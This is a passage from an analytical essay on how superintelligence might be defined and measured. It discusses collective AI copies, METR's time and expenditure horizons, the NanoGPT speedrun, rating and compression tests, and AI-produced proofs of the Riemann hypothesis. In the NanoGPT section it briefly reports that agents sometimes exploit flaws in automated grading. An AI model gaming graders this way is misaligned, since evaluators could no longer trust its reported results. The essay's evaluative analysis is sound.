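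The copies may well go on to build a superintelligence, but that shouldn't count towards whether they meet the definition themselves. Genewein and colleagues chose their terms so that the human team couldn't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. It seems fair to apply the same rule to the copies. Otherwise, they would pass the test because of a system that doesn't exist yet.

### The sped-up dog

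The best-known objection to the idea that speed can make up for lower-quality thinking is the sped-up dog from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Even with a thousand years to think, the dog wouldn't discover that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and neither would a million such dogs running in parallel.

Vinge saw limits for fast human minds too. He thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He also guessed that a mind running a million times faster than ours would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

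The dog example is a good reason to doubt that fast human-level copies could have thoughts as far above ours as ours are above a dog's. But the best-group standard doesn't require such thoughts, because the copies only have to beat groups of humans, who can't have them either. The example is a problem for the argument only if the gap between some people and others is roughly like the gap between people and dogs, so that an ordinary expert could never achieve what a genius does.

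In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message sent before he published his definition, Bostrom (1997) tried out an argument that even dogs could execute a superintelligent program. He reasoned that anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so a person whose mind ran fast enough could execute a superintelligent one. For dogs, he proposed training twenty poodles to press a paw in response to coloured lights, then running scans of their brains on an enormous computer. Bored dogs make mistakes, but rarely all at once, so the majority would decide each step, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

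Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the resulting intelligence would belong to the program and not to the dogs. Bostrom had also assumed that somebody already had a superintelligent program, but writing one is the hard part. This seems right, so the fact that a human-level mind can follow any instructions doesn't by itself settle the question about copies.

Finney thought an average person would never arrive at general relativity, no matter how long they tried. He suggested testing this by giving an ordinary person unlimited time on the hardest Mensa puzzles, though he worried about cheating. Another *Re: Genius dogs* message disagreed, arguing that a dog's brain is too limited but that a human not very far above average might arrive at the theory.

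### A million average physicists

AISafety.info agrees with Finney and applies the same view to groups, arguing that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Nobody can test this directly, and a million physicists might do better than ten thousand, but there is some indirect evidence.

A small experiment from 1932 shows why this question is hard to settle. The psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports that the groups did much better on the problems that anyone solved, mostly by solving them more often. But no individual or group solved the last two problems. A much larger group might have included someone who could.

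The history of science offers some support for the idea that enough human-level copies could amount to a superintelligence. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, took such cases to suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough scientists pay attention to the problem. For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them independently.

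Merton still thought geniuses mattered. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that a genius is "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". If he was right, enough other scientists could match a genius, and someone who can copy scientists at will could make that many, even if it took a million.

But many of the independent discoverers were geniuses themselves. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world could have had it without Newton, but this doesn't mean average mathematicians could have invented it. David Hilbert, who reached the equations of general relativity at almost the same time as Einstein, was one of the greatest mathematicians alive and had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory a few months earlier.

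The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset held that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested this using citations in about 868,000 papers from 2003. They reasoned that if Ortega were right, the most-cited papers would rely on middling earlier work as much as other papers do. They found that the most-cited papers relied more than other papers on highly cited earlier work. The pattern was strong in the life and health sciences and weaker in the physical and social sciences.

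This is evidence, though not very strong, against simply adding scientists together. Citations leave out technicians and much of the routine work behind an experiment. Bornmann and colleagues also found that top papers cite a fair amount of middling work, and they couldn't tell whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* goes further, estimating that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. The commenter concludes that total progress stayed flat and that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. The commenter blames organisation, because scientists can read only a tiny share of what others write.

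But the count came from lists of significant advances, and people who compile such lists may pick a similar number from each period regardless of how much happened. Others in the discussion think the easy discoveries are gone. One of them, who works on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), recalls that the first prize-winning experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets, attaching wires at exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath. The commenter also doubts that science could keep up its current pace with as few people as it had in the 1700s.

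If problems are getting harder, extra researchers still help, but each advance needs more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but an owner of AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

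### If human intelligence is already collective

The people most sympathetic to adding up minds think it is a mistake to start by comparing copies with a lone genius. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes innovation as something whole populations do, which no more requires a particular innovator than a thought requires a particular neuron. On this view, Einstein was someone in whom many other people's ideas happened to meet.

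Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from better ways of combining minds, while individual brains stayed much the same. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and think a single godlike machine may never exist.

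They also report that the reasoning of a single model instance resembles a debate among several people, and that encouraging this makes the model more accurate. If so, one instance already gets some of the benefit of a group.

This view supports the argument about copies, because it implies that ordinary minds are enough to produce extraordinary results. But it also implies that those results depend on institutions, which an owner can't create just by starting more instances. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of agent societies. *Superminds Test* (2026) found that the agents there did no better than single frontier models at complex reasoning, mainly because most posts got no reply. Nobody had organised these agents, so their performance is poor evidence of what a well-run company of copies could do.

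In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a scientist who admires Evans's work objects that people in groups can also make each other stupider. He takes the falling returns to research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. He suggests that the good and bad effects may roughly cancel out by now, in which case AI agents might get stuck at about our level. But he also thinks people should stop relying on analogies with human society, including his own.

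Copies differ from people in ways that could make them work together better or worse than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that the head of an AI company could fairly literally talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also benefit from their members' different specialties, and how much near-identical models can gain from working together is an open question. An owner could train some copies as specialists, which would make them more like a human team. Some existing agent teams do worse than one agent working alone, so their results don't justify assuming premise 3 for every kind of task.

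### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues accept that extra instances wouldn't make any individual model more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster, would be a superintelligence. They treat how to organise the instances as a separate question, so they are partly assuming that the instances' work can be combined.

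The claim that enough human-level copies amount to a superintelligence is bold, because "human-level" here means the level of a median person. A median person with a hundred lifetimes to study could presumably master accounting or contract law, but it is less obvious that they could master string theory.

The same paper describes how even an enormous number of copies might get stuck. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from things people have written, so they pick up ideas such as force and causality ready-made. They may be unable to form a really new concept from raw observations, which is how people first got those ideas.

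The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

That is probably true, but the comparison isn't quite fair. 20,000 scholars from 1680 wouldn't have reached general relativity after ten years of work on gravity either. People took 228 years to get there from Newton's *Principia*. A better test would be whether many copies of the model, with access to telescopes, could get as far as Newton did.

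If there is a real barrier to copies inventing important new concepts, its effect on the argument depends on whether it is absolute. If no copy can invent one, adding more copies won't help. But very few people ever invent one, and human society took thousands of years to build up the ones we have. If copies invent them just as rarely, billions of fast copies might still produce several a year.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that copies could collectively go far beyond human level even if the barrier held each one back. That is plausible for work that uses existing ideas, including most engineering. But a human team might have a new idea during its ten years, and the copies would lose to it on problems that need one. A definition that requires success on "virtually all tasks" could allow a few such failures, although they would include failures to make some of the most important advances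 in science.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a weak test of whether copies face a barrier to inventing unfamiliar concepts, because people had already supplied the equations and the question. The proof shows that copies can find something new using familiar concepts.

Even copies that had no trouble inventing concepts would still have to wait for experiments to find out which ones match the physical world.

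### Superintelligence as a matter of budget

If the argument works, superintelligence under a collective test is a property of a model together with its hardware. The same weights might fail the test on a server that runs ten copies and pass it in a data centre that runs 100,000. Without any new training, a developer could cross the threshold by moving chips from its customers to a single project, and fall below it again by moving them back.

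This sounds odd because we don't usually think that buying equipment makes anyone more intelligent. It is less odd for groups, because a physics institute that hires 500 more people can take on projects it couldn't before, even though none of its original staff has become cleverer.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence could then be mostly a question of money. The 400 million hours of expert work come to 50 million eight-hour days, or 50 trillion tokens at a million tokens a day. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million output tokens, the job would cost about $2.5 billion. The range is $250 million to $25 billion if a day's work could take anywhere from a tenth to ten times as many tokens. Paying 20,000 experts $200,000 a year for ten years would cost $40 billion. But $2.5 billion may not buy a superintelligence today, because GPT-6 Astra may not match an expert on every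 task and its copies may not combine well enough.

The price should also fall. If computing costs keep falling by a factor of four each year, the $2.5 billion job would cost about $600,000 after six years and $2,400 after ten. A government might notice someone spending $2.5 billion on one problem, but thousands of organisations could spend $600,000.

An old model could cross the threshold without further AI research. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that available computing power grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, leaving out better algorithms. If a company can run 1,000 copies of an expert-level model and its computing power grows at that rate, it could run 46,000 copies of the same unchanged model after about three years.

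The cost could fall more slowly if useful work comes to require larger models that take much more computation to run. Competition could also increase how much AI people need to buy. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders run more copies, so a defender might have to keep spending more to match the attackers.

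## Measuring a threshold that no human can reach

Even if 46,000 copies of an expert-level model could outperform a large team of experts, somebody would still have to test whether they did. People usually judge an AI system by comparing its results with human ones. This comparison gets harder as systems improve, and it is impossible for the collective standards because nobody can produce the human results.

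### Scores and spending

In notes from July 2026, METR uses two curves to compare people with an AI agent on a single task. The curve s_H(x) shows the score a human reaches by spending x, and s_A(x) shows the score the agent reaches. Spending could be measured in time or tokens, but money is the easiest unit to apply to both. The amount spent should cover the whole cost of the work, including any experiments.

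Suppose people and two agents try a task that has no maximum score:

| Spending | People | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| $100,000 | 60 | 32 | 90 |

METR's notes suggest that today's agents resemble Agent 1 on most tasks. They beat people on small budgets but then improve slowly, while people keep finding better answers as they spend more. Agent 2 beats people at every budget. A test capped at $1,000 would make the two agents look nearly equal, so a single score at a fixed budget can hide most of the difference between them.

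At high budgets the human curve describes a group, because $100,000 can pay several people. A system therefore meets the best-group standard on a task if it scores higher than the human curve does at any budget. Agent 2's score of 90 might meet that standard, but a human team with $10 million might score 95, in which case it would not.

Running Agent 1 a second time would probably add fewer than the 25 points it gets for the first $1,000. METR compares an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. A second run mostly returns to branches that the first has already stripped. People are slower, but they can find more kinds of improvement.

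### Difficulty in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

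The time horizon is designed to exclude the kind of work that suits copies best. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many workers. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The time horizon therefore gives some indication of what one instance can do without help, but little of total output.

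Tests of this kind stop working when models become too good for them, a problem testers call saturation. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of the longest tasks, which take people 16 hours. A curve like METR's could put the model's horizon at about 70 hours or about 300 hours, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the test has no tasks long enough to show which is right. Partly for this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

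Longer tasks would help for a while, but someone has to time people doing them. If a task takes an expert ten years, the AI models being tested will be obsolete by the time the human result arrives. Estimating the human times is quicker but less reliable. Even for its present tasks, METR (2026) found that errors in the human times might have inflated the leading models' horizons, and that correcting them could lower those horizons by roughly 30%, with a range of zero to 60%.

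Hours may also not be a good unit for every kind of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay about METR's measure, casts doubt on whether all difficulties fit a common scale of time, using the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism as an example. Thousands of hours of routine accounting would not be equivalent to that discovery, even if both took the same time. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a single number for a model mainly describes its work on software.

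### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR's newer measure uses the whole of both curves. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it still does at least as well as people with the same budget:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Agent 1 is the better hire for someone with less than $10,000 to spend, but someone with more would get a better result from people.

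METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and used an AI model to estimate the work behind the other records. METR put the total at roughly 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. In the later part of the contest, each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, worth around $2,500.

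METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, which is what one or two human contributions usually achieve. Most of the money went on experiments. METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of the money, but doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the final speed-up by much.

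The results depend heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimate of human labor changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and also changes which model comes first. This is worrying because METR is very unsure about that estimate. The contributors spent much of their time on ideas that failed, and one of them estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that METR didn't assign to any particular record.

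The Decoder points out that METR hadn't tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. Agents sometimes exploit flaws in automated grading, so testers need to check surprisingly good results before counting them.

### When the agent wins at every budget

Agent 2 has no expenditure horizon because its curve never crosses the human one. METR accepts that this will eventually happen with real agents, and notes that if it happened throughout AI research, many people would say the field had been automated.

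Another of METR's comparisons with people converts the agent's score into what people would have to spend to match it. People would have to spend $100,000 to match Agent 2's score of 60, and the agent spent only $10,000, so it saved $90,000. But Agent 2's best score is 90, and if no human team can reach that at any price, the saving can't be calculated. METR's time horizon also stops working if an agent passes every task, because there are no failures to show where its ability ends.

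The comparison that survives is a ratio:

cost ratio at a given score = human cost of reaching it / agent's cost of reaching it

For Agent 2, this ratio is $10,000 / $1,000 = 10 at a score of 30 and $100,000 / $10,000 = 10 at a score of 60. Real ratios will usually vary with the score. The ratio is constant only if the agent's curve is the human curve with every cost divided by the same number, as it is here.

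The cost ratio still has to be measured at a score that people can reach, so it can show that a machine is much cheaper than people without showing that the machine is better. A pocket calculator, for example, has an enormous cost ratio at long division. The ratio therefore suits the total-output standard better than the best-human or best-group standard, because an owner with a fixed budget gets a hundred times as much work from a machine that matches human quality at a hundredth of the cost.

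For tests where the best possible score is 100%, METR mentions counting "nines" of reliability. A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many errors, so the scale has no upper limit. But telling three nines from four requires many thousands of questions and an answer key with fewer mistakes than the system makes. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system appears to have only two nines. Once a system is more accurate than anyone who could write the key, the key is more likely than the system to be wrong where their answers differ.

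### Testing a sample of all tasks

Testers can't try every cognitive task, but they could in principle try a random sample, as pollsters do with voters. If a system beats the best human on all n randomly chosen tasks, a tester can be 95% confident that it would lose on less than about 3/n of all tasks. Three hundred wins would suggest that it loses on less than 1% of tasks, and 3,000 on less than 0.1%. That would be good evidence that the system wins on "virtually all" tasks, though no number of wins could prove that it wins on "every" task.

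This only works if the sample is random, and there is no complete list of tasks to draw it from. People who write tests choose tasks that are easy to set and mark. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear rules for success, and METR warns that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A model that won 3,000 clean tasks in a row might still lose many messy ones.

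Several methods try to rank systems above human level without a human to compare them with. Chess ratings are the oldest. In the usual formula, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. If a program is 400 points above the world champion, and a second program is 400 points above the first, then the second is 800 points above the champion without ever having played a person. Adding more programs extends the scale as far as anyone likes. A team of people can have a rating too, so the method could cover groups.

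But chess has rules that decide who won. If two systems write rival plans for reforming a health service, someone has to judge which is better, and the judges may not be clever enough to tell. They might just prefer the plan that reads better. Ratings also stop rising if two systems both play perfectly, since neither can beat the other.

Another option is to let AI write the tests. This works well for problems that are much easier to set than to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but finding them from their product may be extremely hard, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Most valuable skills don't involve problems like this, though. If a model writes both a question about history or military strategy and its answer key, people may be unable to check either, and the test may favour systems that make the same mistakes as that model.

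SuperARC, a test from Hector Zenil and colleagues, relies on compression. The sequence 010101… can be a million digits long and still have a very short description, "repeat 01". A system that finds this description has found the rule that generates the sequence. Better systems should find shorter descriptions of harder sequences. A tester can easily check a description by running it as a program and seeing whether it reproduces the data, so the test doesn't need a human champion. As with Legg and Hutter's score, which draws on the same theory, the shortest possible description is uncomputable, so a tester can see that one system has beaten another but not how much room is left for improvement.

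Compression tests are also narrow, even if good theories are a kind of compression. In Zenil and colleagues' trial, a method designed for such problems did better than language models on short sequences of zeros and ones. That method can't negotiate a contract or write a novel, so a high score on this kind of test doesn't show that a system meets the "virtually all" part of the definition.

### A Kardashev-style scale

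The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a similar scale for AI systems, from simple automation (AAI-0) to superintelligence (AAI-5). Unlike many such scales, it includes formulas.

Testers run the system on a fixed, finite set of tasks in several families, such as programming or web research, with at least five tasks in each. They run "expert ensembles" on the same tasks. For each family F, they calculate a margin:

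m(F) = (average score of the system − average score of the experts) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman if m(F) is at least some threshold, for example 2. Coverage is then the share of families that pass:

coverage = number of families with m(F) ≥ 2 / total number of families

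Suppose a family has 25 tasks, on which the system averages 0.82 and the experts average 0.80. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so the lead of 0.02 gives a margin of 2. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error would be 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, and a lead of 0.001 would give the same margin.

So the margin measures how sure a tester can be that the system is ahead, but it is a poor measure of how far ahead the system is. A tester could turn a tiny lead into a superhuman result just by adding tasks. To require a "significant margin" in the ordinary sense, the scale would also need a minimum difference in scores.

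Chojecki requires coverage of at least 95% and also requires every family to pass. He acknowledges that the second condition implies 100% coverage and says he keeps the 95% as a reminder. In practice, the second condition can fail a system that really is ahead in all 20 families. If its true margin is 3 in each, it has about an 84% chance of passing any one family, because measured margins vary by chance, and only a 3% chance of passing all 20 if the families are independent.

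Chojecki leaves the human side of the comparison rather vague. He doesn't say how many people an ensemble contains, and he allows testers to use the best automated systems in its place. Five specialists working for an afternoon would count as an ensemble, but they would fall far short of the best group that anyone could assemble.

AAI-5 has several other requirements, including low costs, continued self-improvement and a high score for coordination. The coordination requirement has the strange effect of excluding an agent that solves every task perfectly by itself. The score depends on how much better a team of agents does than a single agent with the same total budget, so an agent that gained nothing from a team would score zero. Chojecki combines his ten scores in a weighted geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so the agent's overall score would also be zero.

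He also proves that, under certain conditions, a system at AAI-3 must eventually reach AAI-5. One condition is that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it passes the threshold in every family. A sceptic would presumably reject that condition, so the theorem is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

The scale's main strength is that it requires testers to state their tasks, budgets and thresholds before they begin. With a minimum lead and a clearer description of the experts, it could test whether a system beats small professional teams on a known list of tasks.

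### No control group

Nobody is likely to assemble the team of experts in DeepMind's definition as a control group. A team of 20,000 would cost about $40 billion and leave whole research fields without researchers, and the test would need a separate team for each of many problems.

Measuring small groups of people and extending the curve would be cheaper, but it can give absurd results, as the NanoGPT contest shows. METR found that a 1% improvement cost people about the same throughout the later records, while training speed roughly doubled. If that continued, another $2.5 million, ten times the value of contributors' time so far, would buy 1,000 more improvements of 1% each and cut the training time from 86 seconds to under 4 milliseconds. METR doubts that the cost would stay the same over a much wider range, and a $40 billion team would cost 160,000 times as much as contributors' time has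 been worth so far.

The total-output standard needs an even bigger control group, made up of everyone alive. People therefore use substitutes.

Tokens are the easiest to count, but better models often need fewer of them for the same job, so a company could switch to a better model, get more done and appear to produce less. An agent that uses a million tokens without making progress also adds as much to the total as one that uses a million to find a cure. The count depends, too, on what the operator asks for. In the NanoGPT runs, METR's software encouraged agents to continue until they reached a large token limit, because they often declared themselves finished too early.

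AI's share of the world's computing power has the opposite problem, since it doesn't reflect better software. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same chips could do 27 times as much after three years, but AI's share of computing would be unchanged. The share also can't go above 100%, so it would saturate like a test that is too easy. And because it counts only chips, it leaves out human thinking.

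Economic value looks like a better measure, because customers usually don't pay for useless work, but it shrinks as prices fall. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests fell 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, a company that sold the same amount of work each year would lose 92% of its revenue after one year. Valuing the work at what human workers would have charged avoids this problem but overstates AI's output. If someone asks a chatbot for 30 versions of a birthday message, this method adds 30 copywriting fees, though nobody would have paid even one.

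The speed of scientific progress is closest to what most people care about, and the hardest to measure. METR describes several attempts to measure it in AI research, with quite different results. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos led its staff to merge eight times as much code, while staff estimated they had become about four times as productive. Another set of self-reports, from METR, put the gain at about twofold. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

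Another approach is to measure results, such as how quickly models improve. Faster improvement might come from AI systems doing research, but companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. METR points out that evaluators have to separate these causes before crediting AI. Results also lag behind any speedup, because a laboratory that works faster still has to produce better models before anyone can measure the difference. In medicine, clinical trials could add years to the delay.

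None of these substitutes shows when AI overtakes humanity's total output, because nobody has measured that total in the same units. They can show change, though. If tokens, revenue and research results all rose a hundredfold while the human workforce stayed the same size, the exact crossing point would matter less.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems offer a way around the missing control group, because humanity has already tried them. The best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

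ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to complex numbers where the sum doesn't settle on a value. The hypothesis is that the extended function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly ½. If true, it limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

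In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported that AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof that human experts had been able to unpack. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The proof's correctness isn't in doubt, because the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the reasoning. This checking didn't require anyone to be as good at number theory as Alpöge and Claude, so proofs are one of the few kinds of work where people can reliably check answers they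 could not have produced.

At first sight, AI seems to have clearly outperformed humanity on the Millennium Prize Problems. People solved one of the seven in the first 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them. AI played a central part in solving two more, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, within three months of 2026.

But as with Navier–Stokes, past human attempts show only the least that a well-organised group could do. If 100 mathematicians had worked full time on the Riemann hypothesis every year since 1859, they would have spent 16,700 person-years on it, about a twelfth of what 20,000 experts would spend in ten years. On the other hand, generations of mathematicians could wait for new theories to mature, which a ten-year team could not do, so it's hard to say which group would have had the better chance.

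The fixed date in DeepMind's definition makes the comparison less even. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A team with only the knowledge of 2010 would have to rediscover anything it needed from the 16 years since.

The proof also wasn't the work of AI alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. METR calls such work hybrid and gives it a separate curve from the human's and the agent's. The result shows that a mathematician with Claude did something no mathematician had done without it,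 but to apply a definition that compares AI with people, we need to know what Claude would have done given only the question.

OpenAI's October release comes closer to testing that. Torres describes Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's 377 published results, most of which came from a single prompt. People contributed much less to each of OpenAI's proofs, but they still chose the problems. The number of successes also means little without the number of attempts. Solving 377 of 400 problems would be astonishing, but solving 377 of 100,000, or about 0.4%, might only show that the list contained some easy ones.

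Open problems are a biased sample even if testers count every failure. People haven't solved any of them, so each AI success counts as outperforming humanity, and the list leaves out everything that people do easily and AI does badly. Mathematics is also over-represented because it is easy to check. Genewein and colleagues mention other results from 2026, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux operating system. These kinds of work are very different, but a computer can check much of both.

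A fairer test would fix a list of problems in advance, give AI systems and human teams the same budget, and count what each solved. The problems should come from many fields and include some that people consider moderately easy. The human teams would still be far smaller than 20,000 people. But if AI systems beat teams of 100 by a wider margin than they beat teams of 10, for example, it would be hard to believe that even larger teams would catch up.

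### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians think solved problems are the wrong thing to count. On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. In the text, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields but object to the way AI companies use those problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, describes growing alarm in the profession, and more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week.

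The signatories' main argument is that solving a problem is a tool and a proxy for understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a famous problem is a landmark. When people solve one, they have usually found a new method or concept, which others then simplify over many years until students can learn it. If a machine produces only a verdict of true or false, the problem is settled, but mathematics may have gained much less than it would have from a human solution. The signatories fear that producing verdicts quickly could even destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

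The Riemann proof is a good example of this worry. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for those.

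Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof classifying the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages across many papers, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may need to work together to interpret AI proofs too, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw.

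Both sides could be right. The Riemann proof may become as clear as any other in ten years, and Rubinstein's page already links to a check of a shortened version from 25 November, five days after the original. For now, though, the proof is stronger evidence that AI can help find proofs than that it can explain them.

Explaining is also a cognitive task, so a system has to be good at it to meet either the best-human or the best-group standard. Testers could give one group of graduate students an AI's account of a proof and another group the best human account, and see which group solves more new problems using the proof's method. The students' own ability would limit the scores. If no human could understand an idea, even a perfect explanation would fail, and the test could not distinguish that explanation from a bad one.

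## How the choice of standard changes a forecast

A forecast of superintelligence is only as clear as its definition, but people usually repeat the date without the definition. Most published forecasts use something close to the best-human standard. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have also made forecasts that use a collective standard, which sound similar but would come true under quite different conditions.

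### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. In December 2021 one user, casens (2021), asked how long superintelligence would take to follow "weak" AGI. The question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, defines a superintelligence as an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 "as well or superior to the best humans in their domain".

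The words "as well" mean that a tie counts, so the formula for the best-human standard uses ≥ instead of >. Noughts and crosses, which the best players can always draw, therefore no longer prevents an AI from passing. An AI that exactly matched the best person at everything would pass, although Bostrom's 1998 definition requires it to be much smarter than the best humans.

In another way the question is stricter than any of the three standards, because some of its tasks are physical, such as playing sports at the top level and preparing and serving food. The AI doesn't have to do every task itself. It may design sub-agents, which could include robots that beat professional footballers and a separate system that does brain surgery. It also has up to seven days to learn or invent whatever it needs for a task. It's unclear whether designing a robot footballer in that week is enough, or whether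 somebody has to build the robot.

DeepMind's definition denies the human team this kind of indirect help, but here the AI gets credit for whatever it builds.

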